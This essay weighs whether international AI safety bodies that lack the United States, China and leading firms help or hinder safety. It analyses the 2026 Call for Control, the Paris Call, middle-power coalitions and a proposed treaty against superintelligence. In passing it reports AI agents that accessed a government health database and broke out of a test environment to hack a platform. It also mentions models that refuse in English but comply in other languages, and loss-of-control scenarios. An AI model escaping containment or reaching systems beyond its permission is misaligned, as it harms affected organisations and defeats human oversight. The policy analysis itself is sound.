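# Do international AI safety bodies help or hinder safety when the major developers stay out?

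## What it means for an AI safety body to lack the major developers

International AI safety bodies are the agreements, networks and institutions that governments, sometimes with companies, set up to reduce the risks of advanced AI. A few companies in the United States and China build most of the systems that these bodies are meant to make safer. Many of the bodies don't include the US government, the Chinese government or the companies themselves, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether such bodies are worth having.

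A recent example is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments used the term in nearly the same way in the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that the term there covered any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

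The text, which stands in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
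- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison describes an ambition because, as the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call is not binding and does not create an agency, set thresholds or start a testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

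Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China signed, and El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report, noted that the published text does not explain why. A day later the journalist Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and listed Britain, France, Japan and India as also missing.

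It is uncertain how many leaders have joined since. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a 30 October summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, puts the number of endorsing leaders at more than 30. That figure is plausible but second-hand. Two days earlier, Støre and Stubb had held an online follow-up meeting with leaders from 31 countries, according to Norwegian government information cited in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). This doesn't confirm the number of endorsements, because leaders could attend without endorsing the text. The meeting produced a plan for experts from interested states to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

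### How concentrated frontier development is

The absence of just two states, the United States and China, matters because AI development is concentrated in them. They host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge AI models, about 85% of the world total, while all other countries released 13.

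The model count is two years old, which is a long time in this field. It also gives every model the same weight, so it is a poor guide to who holds the strongest ones. And a country that hosts computers may not control them, since a foreign company can own the data centre. Even with these caveats, development looks far from evenly spread. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reaches a compatible judgement by another route, concluding that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole AI "stack", the chain of technologies on which AI depends.

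A "middle power" here is a state that has economic or diplomatic weight but does not develop frontier AI on the American or Chinese scale. The category is loosely defined. ECFR includes the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, while LaForge and Orr, as summarized by PYMNTS, add Brazil and South Africa and leave out Britain, Canada and Australia.

ECFR's numbers are by country, and shares by firm would depend heavily on which models count as frontier. A second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, gives a rough picture by firm. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Two of these are among the best-known frontier developers, but Google and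 Meta, two of the largest American firms, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

"Major developer" can therefore mean either a state that hosts frontier development or a firm that does it. Safety bodies include one without the other often enough that it helps to specify which is missing. A firm's "home state" is the state whose law and government have the most direct power over it. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that is the United States.

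### Kinds of absence

An "outsider" is any state or firm that has not joined a given body, but outsiders vary widely in how closely they are tied to it. The clearest case is a state that never signed and so owes the members nothing, such as the United States or China with the Call for Control.

A state may also sign a treaty but fail to ratify it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Ratification is the step by which a state formally accepts a treaty as binding, and until then a signatory has at most a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Or a state may ratify a treaty and later withdraw, which can be harder on the other members than if it had never joined, because they made their own commitments expecting it to share the burden. Neither case can arise with the Call for Control or the Paris Call, because declarations of this kind are not ratified, and a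 government that loses interest can simply stop acting on them.

Some governments attend without signing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but only France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the declaration. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone also took part without signing, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some treaty bodies formalize this position as observer status. Observers hear what the members know and can argue over the wording without promising anything. This is limited participation, but it keeps a channel open to a government that might join later.

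Finally, a firm and its home state may make different choices. In Paris, three large American firms joined even though the American government did not. Along with the other developers, they promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. These are real promises about the right things, but the firms may not keep them if doing so becomes expensive. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported, and it sets no shared risk limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they would work without the United States and China.

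The reverse arrangement has a state inside the body and its firms resisting. This looks worse, and in the short run it may be, because the firms hold the technical information and can be slow to hand it over. But a home state can pass a law, fine a company and take it to court. For any duty that costs a firm serious money or time, an unwilling firm under a committed government is probably the better bet than a willing firm under an absent one. (The firm can of course lobby its government to weaken the commitment, and a body that counts only signatures will not notice.)

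The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States signed the ministerial statement, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories. Neither state signed the Call in September 2026. The two states may be steadily retreating from such statements, but the texts also became more demanding. At Bletchley, governments agreed on a shared view of the risks and on more cooperation, while the Call raises the prospect of an institution that verifies compliance. Perhaps states sign more readily when a text commits them to little. Three documents, with a change of American administration in between, are too little evidence to show which explanation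 is right.

### Four jobs, and what absence does to each

How much the absence of the major developers matters depends on what the body is for. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues that AI governance should be spread across several arrangements, each with as many participants as its function needs, rather than consolidated in one place. That idea can be extended to a single safety body, which can do four jobs and needs the major developers much more for some of them than for others.

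**Pooling knowledge** means sharing test methods, research and reports of what has gone wrong. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government institutes that study AI risk, does this. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, its members describe it as a forum for technical expertise and a common understanding of risks and remedies. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI also pools knowledge, and it released a brief on loss of human control alongside the Call, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Knowledge isn't used up when more people use it, so if researchers in Oslo find a better way to test whether a model conceals its abilities, a company in California can adopt it the next day, whatever its government has signed. When developers stay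 out, members have less knowledge to share, because developers know things about their own models that nobody outside can find out, but members keep the knowledge they have pooled.

**Setting standards** means agreeing on what counts as an adequate test, a reportable incident or a safe release. A standard can spread without the home state, because a firm may find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to keep several versions of a product. But if the leading firms didn't help write it, the standard may fit their systems badly, and they have an easy excuse to ignore it. Wyckoff holds that wider access to standards bodies, especially for poorer countries, makes the resulting standards more legitimate, in the sense that more people have grounds to accept the body's right to make them. A body without the United States might therefore produce standards that most countries see as more legitimate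 but that the leading firms use less.

**Verification** is checking, by inspection or technical means, that parties do what they promised. The major developers' absence starts to matter here because an inspector needs access to a model, its training records or a data centre, and whoever controls it can refuse. A firm may grant access voluntarily, as the Paris signatories have said they will, but it can also decide which tests to allow and when to stop. A verification body whose members host little frontier development could inspect every member perfectly and still learn almost nothing about the most dangerous systems.

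**Restriction** means forbidding or limiting an activity, such as training models above some level of capability before developers can show that they control them. Scientists and other experts who have called for international "red lines" on AI want restriction combined with verification, through a list of prohibitions, auditable checks and an independent body to oversee both, according to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*.

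Absence does the most damage to restriction, and a little arithmetic makes the reason clear. Suppose the members account for a share *s* of some risky activity and cut their own part of it by a fraction *r*. Suppose also that a fraction *l* of what they give up moves to outsiders. This movement is called "leakage". The worldwide reduction is then

*s* × *r* × (1 − *l*).

If every country except the United States and China joined, the members' share of the activity, *s*, would be about 0.1, using ECFR's supercomputing figure as a crude proxy. If the members stopped completely and none of their work moved to the two outsiders, the world total would fall by 10%. If half of the work moved, the total would fall by 5%. The outsiders would benefit from any added safety without restricting their own work, which economists call "free-riding".

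Even this formula overstates what a partial agreement can achieve, because it treats the danger as something that adds up, like carbon dioxide emissions. Some of the risks that worry people most, such as a system escaping its developers' control, depend on the most capable model anywhere. If that model belongs to an outsider, the members can give up all their own models without reducing the danger. However, members can restrict what firms sell and run on their territory, wherever those firms come from, which gives them leverage over outsiders that the formula leaves out.

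### What "help" and "hinder" mean

Whether a safety body without the major developers helps or hinders safety depends on what would exist in its place, though people often argue as if it could be judged on its own. There are at least three possible alternatives.

A safety body that publishes even one useful test method is better than no body at all, unless it leads people to relax precautions they would otherwise have taken or uses more of its members' resources than the added safety is worth.

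A joint body is harder to justify when the alternative is national law, since a country could require testing of every model sold within its borders without consulting its neighbours. A joint body improves on that if it adds a larger market, shares the cost of expert staff, or spares firms conflicting rules. It makes things worse if the members settle on a weaker common rule than the strictest of them would have adopted alone. Much depends on what the members would have done without it. ECFR wrote in early 2026 that most middle powers had little interest in governing AI and put innovation first, citing Japan's and India's light approaches. If that is right, most of the national laws a joint body might displace would never have been passed. The signatures on the Call count somewhat against ECFR's view, though signing a non-binding text commits the signatory to little.

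The hardest comparison is with a later and wider body, one that includes the United States and China. Call the value of the narrow body *N* and the value of the wide one *W*. Let *p* be the chance of getting the wide body if nobody builds the narrow one, and *q* the chance if somebody does. If the two values simply add up, building the narrow body is worthwhile when

*N* > (*p* − *q*) × *W*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wide body would be worth ten times as much as the narrow one, and that building the narrow one lowers the chance of the wide one from 30% to 25%. The expected loss is then half the value of the narrow body, which is still worth building. If the chance drops to 15% instead, the loss is one and a half times that value, and the narrow body is not worth building. If the narrow body makes the wide one more likely, because it gives the great powers something to join,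 there is no trade-off, provided that the narrow body does no net harm itself. Timing also matters, because a wide body that arrives after a catastrophe is worth much less. Nobody can measure these quantities, but a good deal of the disagreement is about whether the narrow body makes the wide one more or less likely.

There are three main positions on safety bodies that lack the major developers. Some people hold that these bodies help. LaForge and Orr, for instance, want middle powers to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept mandatory testing and independent audits. Others hold that such bodies hinder safety because they burden their members and give false assurance while the major developers carry on. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* accordingly urges safety advocates in middle powers to focus on their own countries' interests instead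 of global governance. A third group holds that agreement has to start with the United States and China. *Middle powers in AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lends this view some support by warning that wide participation could produce a proposal too ambitious for either superpower to accept.

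## The case that such bodies help

People who think these bodies help tend to agree with their critics that neither Washington nor Beijing can be expected to hold back its own AI industry soon, and they conclude that other countries have to start. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint after the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, called hopes for meaningful US-China collaboration on safety "increasingly a fantasy", because each side can use the other's speed as an excuse. Alex Capri, in the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, says middle powers in Europe and parts of Asia, along with Australia and Canada, should build safety frameworks, though he adds that they will have to work closely with Silicon Valley.

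Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, an annual review by more than 100 experts, appeals more to national interest. In June 2026 he opened a discussion of the report at the British High Commission in Ottawa, which BetaKit covered in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. He said countries like Canada could lose a lot in the AI race, including if others use AI "simply to dominate us economically". He added, "Safety is the only way that we can truly reap the benefits of AI." He had earlier told a side event in New Delhi that it was up to the governments of such countries to unite and break the deadlock between the superpowers.

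The other speakers in Ottawa were anonymous, and some said bluntly that a middle power can do little alone. One policy adviser wanted a coalition because "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. Another participant had just been to California and reported that people at several frontier companies want middle powers to step in because they don't trust the American government to act in good faith. This is weak evidence, since it is an anonymous account of private conversations. BetaKit also noted that Washington had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before. Some in the room hoped Carney would organize the middle powers, but he had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

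LaForge and Orr, in the commentary that PYMNTS summarized, argue that voluntary promises by companies can't make up for the lack of meaningful regulation in the United States. They want middle powers to prepare a joint agenda, with clear red lines for frontier development, for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. The measures that they and most other advocates propose would promote safety in four ways, some of which require far more from outsiders than others.

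### What members can use at once

A member country that develops no frontier models still uses them in its hospitals, banks and ministries. When one of these systems fails on its territory, the country can investigate without asking the US government. If members describe incidents in the same way, a regulator in Singapore can read a report from Spain and check whether a hospital there runs the same model with the same fault. The members' institutes can then turn the incident into a test and run it on the model's next version.

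Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) sets out a plan that it credits to Costa Rica. By 2027, coalitions of states would agree on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, incident reports that each country's system can read, and methods for evaluating models in several languages. The plan is appealing because these steps are technical, so governments can take them even while geopolitical tension is rising.

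LaForge and Orr would add shared testing facilities and pooled funding for safety research institutes. This makes most sense for small countries. Estonia, for example, could hardly staff a full evaluation institute, but it could lend three good people to a joint one. A panel described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* pointed to the ASEAN AI Safety Network as a way for Southeast Asian states to pool resources like this.

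Members could probably contribute most by testing models in many languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Swahili or Latvian, and an American company has less reason to check for this than Kenya or Latvia does.

This is the surest of the four routes, but it rarely reaches systems that a company is still training or using only internally, and some of the worst risks could arise from those systems.

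### Standards that are ready when a crisis comes

Governments often write safety rules in a hurry after an accident, and they tend to use whatever text already exists. Even without the major developers, members of an international body could draft a standard beforehand, test it on the models they can access, and fix what doesn't work. After a serious incident, a government that had shown no interest could then adopt the tested standard.

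LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, along with pandemic preparedness and climate policy, as a precedent for collective action. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reportable events in 1985. The episode is good evidence for preparing early. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders will adopt a text they had no part in writing, because both superpowers already belonged to the agency.

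An outsider may also have its own draft ready. BetaKit raised the possibility that the United States would set the standard before the middle powers did. The middle powers' preparation would then still help if American officials borrowed from it, but nobody can count on that. This route also assumes that governments can recover from the first serious accident.

### Bargaining as a bloc

An AI company could stop selling in Norway without losing much revenue, but it could not so easily give up the EU, Canada, Australia and India together. If they all set the same condition for entry, the company has a reason to meet it. If that condition is a test before release, customers in non-member countries benefit too, since they will often get the same model. LaForge and Orr consider this approach particularly effective.

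The columnist in Mint makes a similar case, arguing that a coalition "needn't beat the US or China on frontier AI". The coalition would make access to markets and public institutions depend on measurable commitments, starting with disclosing training data and energy use, reporting incidents, and having systems independently evaluated before they enter sensitive fields such as policing. Several of these conditions concern how people use a model, so they would do more against discrimination by a police algorithm than against a dangerous capability that appears during training.

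Pooling also addresses a dilemma that *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes. A state that adopts American or Chinese AI becomes dependent on the supplier, which could restrict the service, withhold its best models or impose bad terms. A state that avoids these systems may fall behind economically and militarily. If mid-sized economies combined their AI resources, they would have enough to challenge this situation.

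But a coalition would have to agree on what to bargain for. Forethought, a research organization, discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and receive access to frontier AI in return. Brookings favors modest collective effort that avoids confrontation with either superpower, to keep dependence from turning into subordination. These are sensible goals for a middle power, but they compete with safety. A government that uses its leverage to secure access to the strongest models has less left to demand that companies delay or restrict them.

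### A core that grows

In the fourth route, a few willing states start a body that others can join later. Each new member adds a market, experts and money, so the next country gains more from joining than the last one did. If members also put outsiders at a disadvantage, staying out becomes steadily harder. The President of the Republic of Finland left the Call open for other leaders to endorse, which is the first step in this process, but so far members get nothing from it that outsiders don't.

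Many who favour this route see the coalition as a way to bring in the major developers eventually. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain in October to advance cooperation among middle powers. Two months later, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but would need the United States and China on board. The two positions are compatible if the coalition gives Britain something to bring to the superpowers. LaForge and Orr envisage a similar sequence, in which middle powers encourage both countries to adopt stronger safeguards.

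### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

AI Scenarios, which published *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), has made the most detailed and by far the most forceful proposal for such a coalition. The proposal aims to stop anyone, including superpowers, from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The earlier paper explains why middle powers would want this. Once AI systems can do the main work of AI research, the country with the best system improves it fastest, and its lead keeps growing until it can overpower everyone else. AI Scenarios predicts that, without international coordination, such a race will end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader, or people lose control of the AI and it destroys or disempowers humanity.

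A middle power can't win this race, so it may ally itself with one superpower and hope, a strategy that the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to pay off, the patron has to get there first, keep control of its AI, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. Even if each of these had a 70% chance, given success on the ones before, the chance of all four would be only 24%. (The 70% is invented, but it takes quite optimistic numbers to make the wager look safe.)

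The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a lead in automated research keeps growing. If rivals can copy advances quickly, or if progress levels off, no country gets an overwhelming advantage and the case for drastic measures is weaker. AI Scenarios considers a plateau and describes remaining risks from new weapons, mass manipulation and concentrated power, but it does not forecast that case in detail.

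The agreement would complement a verification framework, a set of rules and inspections that prevents ASI if enough states accept it. For a model of such rules, the drafters point to Articles IV to IX of a treaty text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and their text would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed safely. The middle-power agreement deals with a different problem, namely how a coalition can push other states into such a framework when few have joined at the start. It would work as follows:

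1. States sign, but the agreement has no effect until the signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. This is a minimum participation clause, a rule that binds members only once enough states have joined. Until then nobody pays any costs or provokes a superpower, and governments can see who else is willing.
2. Once the agreement is in force, members restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for such restrictions.
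3. The agreement sets red lines for AI research outside the verification framework and ties a penalty to each. As an outsider crosses them, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence. They would recognize the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would open the way to military force.

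All members would impose each penalty at the same time. An outsider would know in advance which penalty a given step would bring, and it would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

The drafters hope that rivalry between the superpowers will eventually draw both into the coalition. As the coalition grows, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would face economic isolation. They think the superpowers could then start cooperating instead of racing.

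*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports part of this reasoning with a game-theoretic model. It finds that a moratorium can serve a superpower's own interest if the cost of an uncontrolled ASI exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy, although the scope for this currently looks limited. A simplified version shows where the coalition comes in. Let *B* be what a superpower expects to gain from racing, *D* the damage it expects from losing control of its AI, and *S* the cost of the coalition's penalties. If it can trust its rival to stop as well, it does better by joining when

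*D* + *S* > *B*.

With invented values of 40 for *B* and 25 for *D*, the penalties must exceed 15. If progress in automated research raises *B* to 70, they must exceed 45. But if the superpower's leaders come to believe that *D* is 50 while *B* is still 40, they would stop without any penalties. Persuading Washington and Beijing that the danger is real would therefore have the same effect as sanctions and be much less burdensome.

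### Could the Call's signatories bring it into force?

The first signatories of the Call for Control are the nearest thing to an existing coalition of this kind, which makes them worth checking against the two thresholds. The first threshold is $23.67 trillion, based on a 2025 world GDP of $118.35 trillion (World Bank, *Gross Domestic Product for World*, 2026). The second is 1.643 billion people, based on a world population of 8.215 billion (World Bank, *Population, Total for World*, 2026).

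TickerLeague's *World countries ranked by GDP*, which credits its data to the World Bank, covers 19 of the 20 signatory countries, whose economies total $17.7 trillion. The missing country, the United Arab Emirates, would need an economy larger than Germany's to close the gap of almost $6 trillion. The signatories fall much further short on population, with roughly half a billion people in total.

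| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories of the Call | 15% | 6% |
| Signatories and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% |
| Signatories and India | 18% | 24% |
| Signatories, India and Brazil | 20.2% | 26% |
| Signatories, the rest of the EU and India | 28% | 27% |

The GDP shares leave out the Emirates, and the population shares use rounded national figures. Counting leaders who endorsed the Call after the launch would raise the figures in both columns somewhat.

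So the signatories meet neither threshold. Adding the rest of the EU is plausible, since the European Commission has signed the Call, and would take them past the GDP threshold, but they would still have less than half the population they need. Adding India instead would meet the population threshold and leave a GDP gap that any one of Brazil, Britain or Japan could fill.

Without India or China, the population threshold is very hard to reach. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh would all have to join, and even then the coalition would only just pass it and would still fall slightly short on GDP. India, which did not sign the Call at the launch, would therefore have nearly a veto over whether the agreement takes effect. The population rule is useful because it prevents a club of rich countries from imposing sanctions in the world's name, but it means a coalition led by Norway,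 Finland or Canada would have to offer India a great deal to join.

The GDP result also depends on the measure. These figures use market exchange rates, which give rich countries a larger share of world output. If the drafters used purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, Germany's share would fall from 4.3% to 3% and the Netherlands' from 1.2% to 0.7%, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week*.

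Neither measure reflects leverage over AI very well. A coalition that included Taiwan and South Korea, which are critical to the supply of advanced chips, could do more to slow an AI programme than a coalition of the same size without them. A leader who endorsed a non-binding Call has not agreed to stop buying American AI services, let alone to embargo the United States.

### What it would cost, and whether there is time

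Members' own trade restrictions would hurt them by cutting their companies off from many of the best models. Members could also face retaliation from China, which has its own methods, and from the United States. A critic of the proposal pointed out that the United States could pressure one country at a time, rather than punish the whole coalition, and make an early exit attractive to the weakest member.

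One of the drafters agreed that this was a good point, which they had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. That might hold a coalition together, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join, especially those already worried about American pressure. The drafter's second answer seems stronger, which is that a government would resist if it truly believed that ASI threatens human survival, or that at best one superpower would control its country in all but name. The plan therefore needs much deeper conviction than most governments have shown so far.

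The danger of escalation is harder to answer. The states that the self-defence clause might be used against have nuclear weapons. The UN Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how far it permits force before one does. Members can agree among themselves that AI research amounts to an armed attack, but that reading would not bind the United States and China. Members could also punish or even attack an outsider by mistake, because research is hardest to observe in a state that has refused inspection.

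AI Scenarios had warned about a similar problem in an earlier paper, which described nuclear red lines against AI development as hazy and impossible to apply gradually, and judged the resulting deterrence "exceedingly shaky". The agreement's gradual economic penalties are an improvement because they give an outsider several chances to turn back. The final step still has the same weakness, and a preventive attack on a leading AI programme is one of the three outcomes the group set out to avoid. The drafters defend the clause by arguing that nuclear rivals can live with a stable balance of terror, whereas a race to ASI may leave a single winner. That argument depends on the prediction that the lead from automated research will last. If the lead turns out to be temporary, the clause would add a risk of war to prevent a danger that did not exist.

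The same critic also argued that American or Chinese leaders will absorb enormous economic losses for a chance at ASI if they think it is two to five years away. The drafters largely agree. They included the harsher measures because they accept that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes victory is close. One drafter would be surprised if a coalition formed early enough that it never needed any of its conditional penalties, but thinks severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepare a military deterrent.

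This is the most serious objection to the plan. The plan's mildest tools work best now, when the fewest governments are ready to use them. Its leverage may also shrink before more governments are ready if, as AI Scenarios forecasts, the superpowers develop their own chip supply chains within a few years. The panel that Digital Watch described put the critical period for effective safety governance at 12 to 24 months. A treaty that has to win over India and then survive American pressure is unlikely to enter into force by then, but states could start using a common form for incident reports in that time.

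## The case that such bodies hinder

Critics who think these bodies do harm have little else in common. Leicht shares many of the safety movement's worries but thinks it uses its influence in the wrong places. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, want the United States to keep its lead in AI and distrust any agreement that might slow it. The Trump administration rejects a global regulator on principle. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, complains that governments are far too timid and wants AI executives to face prison.

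A weak body doesn't necessarily hinder safety. A Call for Control that led only to a yearly meeting would disappoint its supporters, but it would do harm only if it kept the members from adopting a better safeguard or made them miss a real chance of agreement with the superpowers.

### Members pay while others build

Leicht complains that safety advocates treat middle powers as a way to influence American and Chinese developers, an idea he calls "untenable in the world as it is today". He includes market-access conditions, because a firm that can't afford a separate product for Europe has to change how it develops all its models. In his view, such regulation would have countries "spend their precious leverage against the US" for the world's benefit when they could use it to get something for themselves.

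Members may also lose access to products. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that the EU's digital laws had led many AI companies to withhold models from European consumers. If a member restricts its own developers, some of the work may move to non-members.

The larger economic worry behind this is that a superpower can tax its AI companies and redistribute the money, while a middle power whose workers lose their income to American firms has much less to tax. Leicht thinks a gap of 3 percentage points in annual growth is tolerable and one of 10 or more would be an existential problem. Because growth compounds, if two economies start out equal, a gap of 3 points leaves the faster one about a third larger after ten years, while a gap of 10 points leaves it about two and a half times as large.

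He adds that poor and frightened middle powers could become a danger themselves. Those that supply parts of the chip industry might try to halt AI development by cutting off supplies, even though this would be "economically suicidal".

These are serious costs, but most of them come from being a middle power in an AI boom and would exist without any safety body. A body makes its members less safe only if its rules deny them useful systems while leaving dangerous ones unrestricted. This could happen if members banned models that find flaws in software while criminals kept using the same models from abroad. The members' hospitals would then be easier to attack.

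The argument is much weaker against bodies that share information. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australia had signed the Call two days earlier. It couldn't have stopped OpenAI from building the agent, but it has an interest in knowing how the agent got in and whether other countries have seen the same thing.

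Leicht's own alternative would benefit from this kind of cooperation. He wants middle powers to protect themselves against misuse and to fund technologies that help defenders stay ahead of attackers. He expects criminals to target rich middle powers early, because their governments focus less on AI. A country preparing for that would want its neighbours' incident reports. He objects to bodies that try to control how Americans develop AI, but not to joint work in itself, since he also speaks of a "national and collective" strategy for middle powers.

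### False assurance

McBride and Thierer argue that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", and that countries break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake. They think AI is much harder to police than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In those cases governments had a clear goal, and the weapons often needed components that were scarce, expensive or hard to move, which made monitoring possible. AI inspectors need access that developers can refuse, as companies already did with some of the first government safety institutes, and rival states have more to hide than companies do.

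The two authors mainly warn the United States against joining a treaty, because China could use American restraint to catch up. That concern doesn't apply to a body the United States hasn't joined, since such a body can't restrain it. The problem of checking still applies, because members could come to believe that an agreement protects them when none of their inspectors has seen the systems they should worry about most.

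Their article is also dated. They described fears that AI would create new weapons threats as unlikely to come true, and counted stronger cyber defence among AI's benefits. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That makes false assurance more worrying, because the risks it could hide are now greater. Outside access to models has improved somewhat, though. Firms promised in Paris to let independent experts evaluate their models, and the US government says it works with frontier companies on testing. But governments such as Kenya's or Spain's still have to take the results largely on trust.

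Whether false assurance does net harm depends on how much people relax their own checks. Suppose a country's own checks stop 30 of every 100 harmful incidents, and an international certificate would stop another 10. The certificate makes things worse only if officials trust it so much that their own checks stop fewer than 20. That would be a large drop, but a small health ministry might well cut its testing team if it thought an international institute had done the work.

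The Call seems unlikely to have this effect. It warns that AI systems have got around safeguards and broken into real networks, so no minister who reads it will conclude that the problem is under control. A body that issues certificates would create a greater risk, because a hospital manager sees the word "tested" and doesn't read the annex. The body could reduce that risk by printing on each certificate which version it tested, what it tested for, and how much access the developer allowed. It should also refuse to certify a model when it had too little access to judge it. McBride and Thierer give no example of a government that relaxed its precautions because of an AI agreement, so for now the risk is a reason to design certificates carefully but only a weak reason to oppose having a body.

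### Rules written without the developers

A rule can also be bad because the people who wrote it didn't understand the technology. Leicht calls the EU's AI Act "a snapshot of 2023's best and worst assumptions about AI". He says the European Commission moves slowly while the technology changes quickly. An international body would probably be even slower, because many governments would have to agree to each revision. Without the developers, it would also rely largely on published information.

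McBride and Thierer think the first problem is defining "safe" and "fair" and settling who gets to decide. They cite research that found people within most countries disagree about what a well-aligned model looks like, so they see little hope of agreement between countries. They also worry that limits on what AI systems may do could become limits on speech, which the First Amendment protects in the United States.

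An outdated rule can do harm when it replaces a better one. Suppose an agreement requires safety tests only for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less, the most worrying models fall below the limit. Members that had no rule before are no worse off, but any that gave up testing models based on their capabilities to adopt the common rule are. A firm might also choose a less well understood training method to stay below the limit.

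Leicht supplies a good part of the reply himself. He says the AI Act's weaknesses apply least to its provisions on general-purpose models, and he calls the safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice "a very effective implementation tool". The Code explains how developers can comply with the Act, and the EU consulted American companies while drafting it, although their government was no party to the law. So a body can lack the home state and still get technical help from its firms. (Firms that help write a rule also have an interest in keeping it loose, so their absence isn't purely a loss.)

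He also has doubts about enforcement, because he expects the firm to call on the US government for help once a requirement becomes really annoying. And he doubts that the Code's transparency rules add enough to SB-53, California's law on frontier AI, to justify the effort. Both doubts may be right, but they would show only that the Act is weak or wasteful, not that it is harmful.

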